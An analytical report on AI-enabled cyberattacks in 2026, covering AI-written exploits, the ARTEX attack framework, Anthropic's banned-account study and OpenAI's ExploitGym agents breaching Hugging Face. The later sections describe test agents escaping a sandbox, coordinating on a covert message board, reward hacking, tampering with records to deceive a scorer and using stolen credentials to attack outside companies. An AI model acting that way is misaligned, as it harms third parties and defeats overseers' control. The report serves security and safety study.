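Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, described a similar change during 2026. In February it wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google's discovery may have stopped them. The group inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained long explanations and an invented severity score. At the time, attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting.

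CyberInsider reported that by September Google had investigated an attack in which a criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The attacker had already compromised an organisation's cloud systems.

On 16 November, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time" (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google based this on a server that attackers had used to prepare their operations and left open to the internet. It held data stolen from victims and a system called exploit_agent, which used several language models. When the makers of popular web software released a patch, the system worked out what the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the stolen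 data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or state as responsible.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that AI ran from end to end with no person involved. The finding that Markovic quotes is narrower, because it covers only discovery and exploitation, which make up the break-in. The server also held scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, but it is unclear from the scripts alone whether an agent or a person ran them. The system was labeled a "pilot" in one place in the files, so its owners may still have been testing it. The case is good evidence of unattended break-ins but weaker evidence of attacks run entirely by AI. Still, it is one of the closest misuse cases so far to an end-to-end AI attack, which nobody had reported when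 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) is a short notice that also promotes the company's security products, and its title is more dramatic than the findings support. According to Markovic, Google's analysts wrote that the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same" and that agent systems "trade stealth for velocity". These systems leave traces that make them easier to catch.

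Many exploits written with AI also fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, repaired two vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably produced them. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. The increase is consistent with attackers using AI more, but the count does not separate exploits made with AI from the rest.

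### ARTEX, an attack system anyone can download

ARTEX is a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organisation allows someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reports that criminals were using ARTEX by August. In one campaign, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

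The alert also described an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The original text said the attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further organisations' accounts. A later version, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. These may have failed, so the later wording does not support a claim of 2,250 break-ins.

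ARTEX works with Claude and GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers most often used it with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. These models were fairly cheap and had no observable safeguards when users described their work as penetration testing. Most of these attacks will therefore not appear in reports by Anthropic and OpenAI.

The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

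In November the FBI wrote that ARTEX needed little human input once someone had set the objective, which would make it capable of full-chain operation. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the FBI's 5 December announcement adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. Both can be true, since an attacker may prefer to supervise a system that could run alone. The FBI named no victims in December and gave no number of incidents, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency stated that week that it had responded to incidents at federal, state, local and infrastructure organisations. This is useful confirmation that attackers are using such systems on real networks, because it comes from investigators who don't sell AI models.

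### Whether lone operators now match states

Anthropic argues from its cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed groups and individuals, and that the main difference between them is now what they want. The activist is its best example, since one person attacked 42 organisations, built the tools and processed the stolen data. The lone attacker who used Claude and a GPT model to break into nine Mexican government agencies is a similar case.

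These cases support the claim about labour, but they are weaker evidence for the claim about skill because several of the attackers already had some skill. ShinyHunters was known for large thefts, the criminal who attacked AI companies had previously attacked other industries, and one of the students had worked in security. Anthropic has not published a comparison of what these people could do with and without Claude.

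By Anthropic's account, none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and most used familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and systems nobody had updated. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The criminals look weaker than state groups at staying hidden, which state groups often need to do for a long time. One ShinyHunters affiliate left a server's address and several access codes exposed. Anthropic also used the Russian group's methods as evidence of who was behind it, which would make little sense if methods no longer distinguished classes of attacker.

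Google partly agrees with Anthropic. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning about reach, meaning how many victims an attacker can handle. An attacker can match a state's reach without matching its skill. Google's November findings likewise stress familiar methods at higher speed. The FBI comes closer to Anthropic's position, stating that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. But the FBI cites outside research for many of the findings in its alert, and being able to start a complex attack doesn't mean matching a state group's results.

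Microsoft (2026) gives AI a smaller role in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. It writes that sophisticated capabilities are getting cheaper and that agents are "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". However, it attributes the lower barriers to entry in cybercrime mainly to specialisation among criminals, some of whom sell access to networks while others supply malware or run ransomware. It expects AI to add to this trend.

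OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 offer little evidence either way. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, are both about covert propaganda. The company's main disclosure about hacking that year was about its own models during testing. The Mexican case and the FBI's alert both involve GPT models, so the focus of these reports does not mean that attackers avoid those models.

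Several organisations with different visibility into the attacks agree most closely on speed, reporting intrusions that take hours. Anthropic describes an attacker who went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and the FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in less time. These times start at different points, and neither organisation says how long a skilled person would take to do the same.

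Lone operators can therefore probably match some state-backed campaigns in number of victims, but there is little evidence that they match the best state groups in skill or stealth. For most potential victims, the savings in time and effort may matter more than skill. Shao points out that when an attack takes little time or effort, companies that were once not worth the trouble become worth attacking. A skilled hacker would have had little interest in spending a week on a business like Brindlecote, the invented furniture maker, but an agent can try to break into it along with dozens of others.

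## What counts of banned accounts show about attackers

Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, which belonged to more ordinary attackers than those described so far. Anthropic banned them for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. They are only some of the accounts it banned in that time.

The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the attack techniques in the summary to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which lists many techniques for each stage of an attack. Phishing, for example, is one technique for getting into a system. Together, the accounts covered all 14 stages and 482 different techniques.

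The 13,873 recorded actions average about 17 per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. The researchers therefore seem to have counted each technique once per account, however many times the attacker asked for it.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection |
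| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of giving the help requested, and a way of using it that allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Claude graded the attackers' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Traditional risk formulas multiply the components of a score, so an attacker who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Guru and colleagues added the components so that they would notice such an attacker early. A high score is not evidence of a breach because, as they acknowledge, the score measures how concerning an account is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

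### What the attackers wanted from Claude

Most of the banned account holders wanted help preparing attacks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware. About 84% used AI for at least one technique to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, taking data out and doing damage together made up 8.7% of the recorded actions.

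Some of the categories are ambiguous. More than half of the accounts used Claude to collect data from a computer, which could mean searching a victim's machine or writing malware that would do so later.

About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, so most of them had an agent available. But the figures suggest that many used it to write code without giving it access to a victim's network, which counts as tool-writing on the scale of autonomy set out earlier.

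The techniques were also mostly familiar. Verizon, the US telecommunications company, worked with Anthropic on its latest yearly study of breaches, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which includes an analysis of 793 banned accounts from the first 11 months of the same period. For each technique that attackers sought help with, Verizon counted the malicious programs and hacking tools already known to use it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. Verizon notes that the counts measure how rare a technique is, not whether it is new, because the analysis could only sort behaviour into categories that MITRE had already defined.

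### Number of techniques and chaining

Among these accounts, using a wide range of techniques now looks like a weak sign of a skilled attacker, though security teams have traditionally relied on it. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The number of techniques also correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Technical skill had a similar correlation with the score (0.28), after the researchers removed skill from the score so that they weren't comparing it with itself.

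Guru and colleagues conclude that the lasting difference between attackers will be the scaffolding they build to let a model move from one stage of an attack to the next with little human input. Their main example is the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, which received the maximum risk score of 100 even though it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. They say it stood out because Claude carried out the steps and used the results of each to choose the next.

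The argument is plausible, but the researchers tested only half of it. The weak correlations are evidence that the number of techniques is a poor guide to the score. To show that chaining is a good guide, the researchers would have had to rate all 832 accounts on how far the attacker let the model chain steps, then check whether the rating predicted harm. Their coding could not capture chaining because ATT&CK has no entry for it, and the evidence for chaining comes mostly from one campaign that Anthropic already knew well.

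Movement through a network was the best marker of risk among those measured. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, since investigators would reasonably assign more potential harm to someone already inside a network.

### Whether attackers became more dangerous

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Nearly all of that rise seems to be a shift from low to medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts it analysed (at most seven) were rated high or critical. Verizon describes the rating slightly differently from Anthropic's published method, so the categories may not match exactly.

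The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so the share can change when Anthropic gets better at catching some kinds of attackers. Suppose an AI developer has 1,500 attackers among its customers in each half of a year, of whom 1,000 are low risk and 500 are medium risk or higher. At first the developer catches one in five of each group. It then gets better at detecting the higher-risk group and catches one in two of them, while still catching one in five of the low-risk group.

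| | Low-risk accounts caught | Medium-risk or higher accounts caught | Medium or higher, as a share of all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 500 | 33% |
| Second half | 200 of 1,000 | 250 of 500 | 56% |

The share rises about as much as it did in Anthropic's data, although the attackers are exactly the same.

The odds that an account is serious are the number of serious accounts divided by the number of low-risk ones. The odds among caught accounts equal the odds among all attackers, multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate for serious accounts to the rate for low-risk ones. Anthropic's percentages correspond to odds of about 0.50 in the first half and 1.28 in the second. Detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic became about 2.5 times as likely to catch and classify a serious account, relative to a low-risk one. If the two rates were equal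 in the first half and their ratio then grew by half, the true share of serious accounts would still have risen from 33.5% to about 46%.

A 2.5-fold improvement in a few months would be large, but some improvement is likely, and the researchers allow for it. Anthropic worked on its classifiers after the extortion and espionage cases of 2025, which occurred around the middle of the study period.

Two parts of the score could also have risen without any change in the attackers. The impact part relies on Anthropic's classifiers, so a better classifier might give the same behaviour more points. A more capable model can raise the vulnerability part, because it can give more of the help an attacker requests. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the model.

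Guru and colleagues cite changes in behaviour as further evidence. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of attack tools by 12%. These changes fit their view that attackers are using AI later in an intrusion, but they are modest compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share rated medium or higher. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the researchers describe the concentration on early stages as stable over the year. Better detection of serious cases would also produce this kind of shift.

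The sample may also understate the danger, because the attackers who are best at avoiding detection are the least likely to be in it. People who use only other developers' models can't be in it at all, and that may include many of the criminals using ARTEX.

Attackers probably did move somewhat towards riskier uses of Claude, but these figures cannot show by how much. They give weaker support to the researchers' claim that a growing number of attackers use AI, because a rising share of a selected sample does not measure the total number of attackers.

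### What breach investigators report

Investigators who work for victims could check these findings, since they learn of attacks whichever model the attacker used. Verizon has the largest set of cases, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, from almost a hundred contributors. But its chapter on attackers' use of AI uses figures from Anthropic's banned accounts, so it isn't an independent check.

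Verizon compared what attackers asked Claude about with its own data on breaches. Of the techniques for getting into a network that attackers asked about, 44% involved phishing, but phishing was the starting point of 16% of the breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is reasonable, though the number of phishing breaches could still have risen if other kinds grew equally fast.

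Some coverage attributed far more to AI than Verizon had measured. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) claims that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. But 31% is the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability, whether or not the attacker used AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), made the mistake easy by attaching the phrase "in an AI world" to the number.

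Other investigators' estimates of AI use range from almost none to a quarter of malicious breaches. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, from the same 12 months as Verizon's data. Sophos' responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video sent over social media. The victim reported it promptly, and it did not lead to a full investigation.

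*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant saw attackers using AI inside compromised systems, including a password-stealing program that looked for AI tools on the victim's machine and used them to search for files. But Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", because most intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Attackers could still be using AI widely, since they can use a model to exploit those failures.

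IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. It reports that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, a share 56% higher than the year before. That matches a rise from the 16% quoted in ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*, but ITPro gives the 16% as a share of all data breaches, not just malicious ones. If the two figures really do use different bases, that difference accounts for some of the rise.

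Much of what IBM counts as AI-enabled attacks is not hacking in the sense used here. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that 45% of AI-enabled attacks worldwide were deepfake impersonation, 19% involved AI-enabled malware and 17% were phishing campaigns. If these are shares of AI-enabled breaches, AI-enabled malware played a part in about 5% of all malicious breaches in the study. The breakdown has no category for an agent carrying out an intrusion.

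The gap between Sophos's one case in 661 and IBM's one breach in four is smaller than it looks, because the two companies counted differently. Sophos counted only uses of AI that it could prove, so its figure is a minimum. IBM relied on what breached organisations reported, and they may recognise a deepfake, or think they do, but guess about other uses of AI. IBM's figure is probably a better guide to how often victims suspect AI than to how often attackers use it.

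### Why AI is hard to see from the victim's side

Suppose Brindlecote, the invented furniture maker, calls in investigators after a theft. Its records show that someone logged in with a sales clerk's password at 2 a.m., searched several machines and copied the customer database. The entries would look much the same whether a person or an AI agent issued the commands. If the attacker had used a model only to write malware, the investigators would have the program but not the conversation that produced it.

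Leaving aside the attackers' own tools, missing records were the second most common problem in the Sophos cases, partly because some firewalls keep records for only seven days, or even one. Sophos also considers it nearly impossible to prove that an attacker used AI to write a phishing email.

In a rare exception from May 2026, Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who had about a dozen AI agents developing and testing malware on a device inside a customer's network. The attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data. Sophos could tell what the agents had done only because the attacker left the development system on a machine that its analysts could examine. They found no sign of AI in the finished malware, so a victim who received only the malware would have had little reason to suspect that AI was involved. Sophos concludes that attackers probably use AI more often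 than any security vendor can prove.

Faster attacks are not direct evidence that attackers are using AI, because attacks can speed up for other reasons. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) describes attackers using AI to try hundreds of targets in parallel, and scans for new vulnerabilities that start within 15 minutes of an announcement. But Kutscher reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand a compromised network to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and attributes this to closer cooperation, with the first group installing the second group's tools in advance.

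Developers, by contrast, can read the requests but often cannot tell whether an attack worked. Matching banned accounts to investigated breaches would show how many of the 832 attackers got into a real network, and what the model contributed when they did. Verizon and Anthropic compared percentages rather than individual cases, and matching cases would be difficult because Verizon's records are anonymous.

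## The OpenAI test that led to the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though no person had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that they were its own. Both companies have published what they saw.

A month later OpenAI published a technical report. On the same day three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, published a separate analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It examined the messages the agents sent each other and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

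### The exercise the agents were working on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. The vulnerabilities come from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from a component of Chrome and related web browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. Each task gives the agent the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The program also runs on a separate practice machine that holds a flag. The agent can read the flag only by running code there that it has no permission to run.

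In the published version of the test, an agent must get the flag by using the flaw it was assigned. A second AI model checks this by reading the record of the agent's work. Agents often used a different flaw when Wang and colleagues ran the test. A few decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for entirely new ones.

Some of the tasks probably have no proper solution, because not every vulnerability can be exploited. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the assigned flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower than the creators' estimate because its version of the test left out the second check, so an agent could solve an "impossible" task by another route.

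OpenAI ran the test without cyber classifiers and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox without internet access. They were not meant to communicate, but all could install software from the same internal server.

### Warnings in May and June

The first signs came during training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task it could not complete, because the task required files from the internet. The agent tried to get online by attacking the shared server, but failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

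Some agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts before the July breach. On 13 May, one searched the site with a publicly exposed login token. On 26 May, agents used six more exposed tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the breach, but that activity was an early sign that agents would use outsiders' credentials when they got stuck.

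By 26 May, agents had also exploited the shared server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and noticed the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

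The agents controlled the server until 4 July, when their activity overloaded it and caused an outage. Investigators found the administrator-level break-in the next day and took the server offline. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, told the server software's maker about the vulnerability and rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

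OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But at least two groups in the company had already seen the board, one in May and another while responding to the June alert. Without that knowledge, the leaders could treat the outage as a server problem. They repaired the server and then let agents attempt the same kind of tasks again.

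Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates what OpenAI admitted. In its technical report, OpenAI says only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The headline is probably right that the breach could have been prevented, since it grew out of tests that OpenAI started after the outage and would not have happened if OpenAI had kept ExploitGym switched off.

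### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

By the evening of 8 July the agents were communicating through the rebuilt server. One of them had concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents needed four hours to develop a universal cheat, which let them work out the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program.

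The agents also got back onto the internet. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for later attacks. On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials online and shared them with the other agents.

The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July, when an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files, including credentials for the company's systems. Later that day, another agent ran its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

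Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after the first success on 11 July. A few agents became coordinators and assigned jobs to the rest, but some agents got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause.

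About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release. It was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The research model led the intrusion, but Sol agents, running without the model's classifiers, reproduced one of its break-ins and copied some private data.

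At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down, but don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

This was full-chain operation on the scale of autonomy set out earlier. OpenAI set an exercise, and the agents found the victim, got in, moved through its network and took data without a person approving any step. But they worked as a very large group, with budgets that let many of them run for days. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about what one agent could do on an ordinary customer's budget.

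### How each company found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a detection system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker that moved through the company's network over a weekend and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) gives a later count of around 17,600 actions over four and a half days, none of them directed by a person. Hugging Face's repairs included an alert that reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

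Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off this kind of safeguard for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but it could not tell which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model without safeguards, and did not list a developer's test as a possibility. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

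OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and only because agents were now breaking into OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them after the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility through this request.

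The two companies' records also match in other ways. Hugging Face had independently found the address of OpenAI's internal server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. The basic facts are therefore better established than in the misuse cases Anthropic reported, where the victims have mostly stayed anonymous.

### What the agents reached

| Where | What the agents reached | What they apparently did not affect |
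|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 servers on which they ran commands, with full control of at least one; credentials for cloud, code and messaging systems; four private code repositories; some private datasets | Public models and the software that Hugging Face distributes |
| Modal | One customer's application, which they fully controlled | Modal's own platform |
| A storage service that OpenAI does not name | One user's account, which they used to keep files and stolen credentials | The rest of the service |
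| OpenAI | Administrator control of the shared server and of a research cluster; access to a service that stores secrets | Customer data and products |

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OpenAI later described a more serious breach. Agents copied some private data into public datasets on the platform, and one downloaded a large private file from a user's account. Another changed a private code repository and proposed an update to Hugging Face's software, but the update was never released. Some of the data they took came from CyberGym, a hacking test closely related to ExploitGym.

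In late July, OpenAI counted four accounts at four outside services that agents had entered with exposed credentials. Its August report describes only the Modal and storage cases in detail, so the effect on the other services is less clear.

The intrusion into OpenAI's cluster on 19 July involved a third model, also internal, from the same family as Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release. Its agents regained administrator control of the shared server by using material left there earlier by the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Stopping those earlier agents would therefore not have been enough to keep others out.

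### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the messages that, by the time of the attack, agents on the board already knew how to produce the flags and mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test. The explanation in OpenAI's technical report is different. It is roughly that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and tried to get them.

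Agents had read the ExploitGym paper and knew about the second check. They expected a model to read the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained by cheating. Some tampered with records of their actions to deceive the automated scorer, although neither investigation found much sign that they were trying to deceive people.

But OpenAI had never built the second check into its version, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

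The unsolved tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Although they made up 22% of the test, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Adjusted for the size of the two groups, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before:

| Tasks | Number in the test | Share of tasks discussed | Share discussed per 100 tasks |
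|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 198 | 93% | 47% |
| Solved at least once | 700 | 7% | 1% |

Agents with unsolvable tasks had a reason to cheat. They also rarely gave up, which gave them more time to discover the message board, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. The figures do not separate these two effects, but a test with only solvable tasks would have reduced both.

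### Reward hacking and how training reinforced it

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that the task's designers did not intend. In one well-known example from about a decade ago, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

It arises from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the software cannot distinguish a cheat from an honest solution, it rewards both equally.

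Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task 100 times and cheats twice, and the scorer doesn't detect the cheating. The 98 honest attempts earn nothing and the two cheating attempts earn full marks, so anything the model learns from that task comes from the cheating.

In the training that preceded the incident, OpenAI found examples of agents being rewarded for hacking. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded.

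According to OpenAI's review, cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. Agents communicated without authorisation at a fairly constant rate, but more serious forms of this, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication spread from exercises in which agents were supposed to work together.

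This explanation of the behaviour is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. The behaviour earned rewards and became more common, and then similar behaviour appeared in the July test. OpenAI writes only that the training "may have contributed". A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and see whether it still attacks outside systems. Wijk and colleagues could not check the explanation because the model's training was outside the scope of their work.

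### A warning about loss of control, or a badly secured test

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, agrees and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, it "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

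Another reading is that OpenAI secured a dangerous test badly and the software was only pursuing the goal it had been given. Willison calls the breach an "accidental attack". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent", but he was talking about OpenAI, not its models.

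Much of the record supports this second reading. OpenAI gave agents with hacking skills a shared server that they had already broken into, assigned them tasks that may have been impossible, and ran them without the monitoring it used on most of its internal coding work. The agents' aims also came from the test, and neither investigation describes an agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face or to escape for its own sake. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents merely noted that their credentials had stopped working.

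Bad security explains how the agents got out, but not why they kept attacking another company. Their instructions limited them to the assigned vulnerability, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. One agent described it as "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's systems, then took a third agent's go-ahead on the message board as permission and ran them. This evidence, published in August, contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July that the software may not have known it was hacking.

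Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". These refusals are evidence that the models could recognise the limits of their task, but 700 agents still joined, which suggests that recognising those limits often did not stop them.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts but might produce useful information for the group, which fits poorly with the idea that each agent was just completing its task. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting credentials for the others. They were still trying to beat the test, but no person had given them the group's goals.

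"Loss of control" is therefore a fair description in a limited sense. OpenAI did not know for more than a week what its agents were doing to another company, and the agents ignored restrictions that they understood. But OpenAI could stop the tests once it looked into them, and began doing so soon after the alert on 19 July. The incident does not show how these agents would behave if they expected people to shut them down, or whether they would have done something much more harmful to pass the test.

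*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly mundane and that its technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. The second criticism is fair, though OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, quotes the reasoning at some length. The criticism of OpenAI's diagnosis is harder to settle. The causes OpenAI lists, such as faulty rewards and impossible tasks, are ordinary engineering problems, but the company has not shown that fixing them would make a more capable model stay within its limits.

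### How much rarer the behaviour is in OpenAI's products

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure how often models attack systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI ran the models with the standing instructions and scaffolding it uses in its products. This supports the view that the test set-up mattered a great deal. It is also better evidence than the company's general assurance that its safeguards would have detected the breach, because it is based on measurements of what the models did.

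OpenAI reports how far the rate of attacks on outside systems can fall, but not the rate itself. If 5% of 20,000 agents attacked outside systems in the research set-up, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten. Even that few could matter, because in July a single request for help was enough to start the main message board, and one agent's success brought in hundreds of others. OpenAI had also withdrawn the research model from use by late July, so the experiments may have involved only other models. The experiments also provide little evidence about misuse, since an attacker can write different instructions and use different scaffolding.

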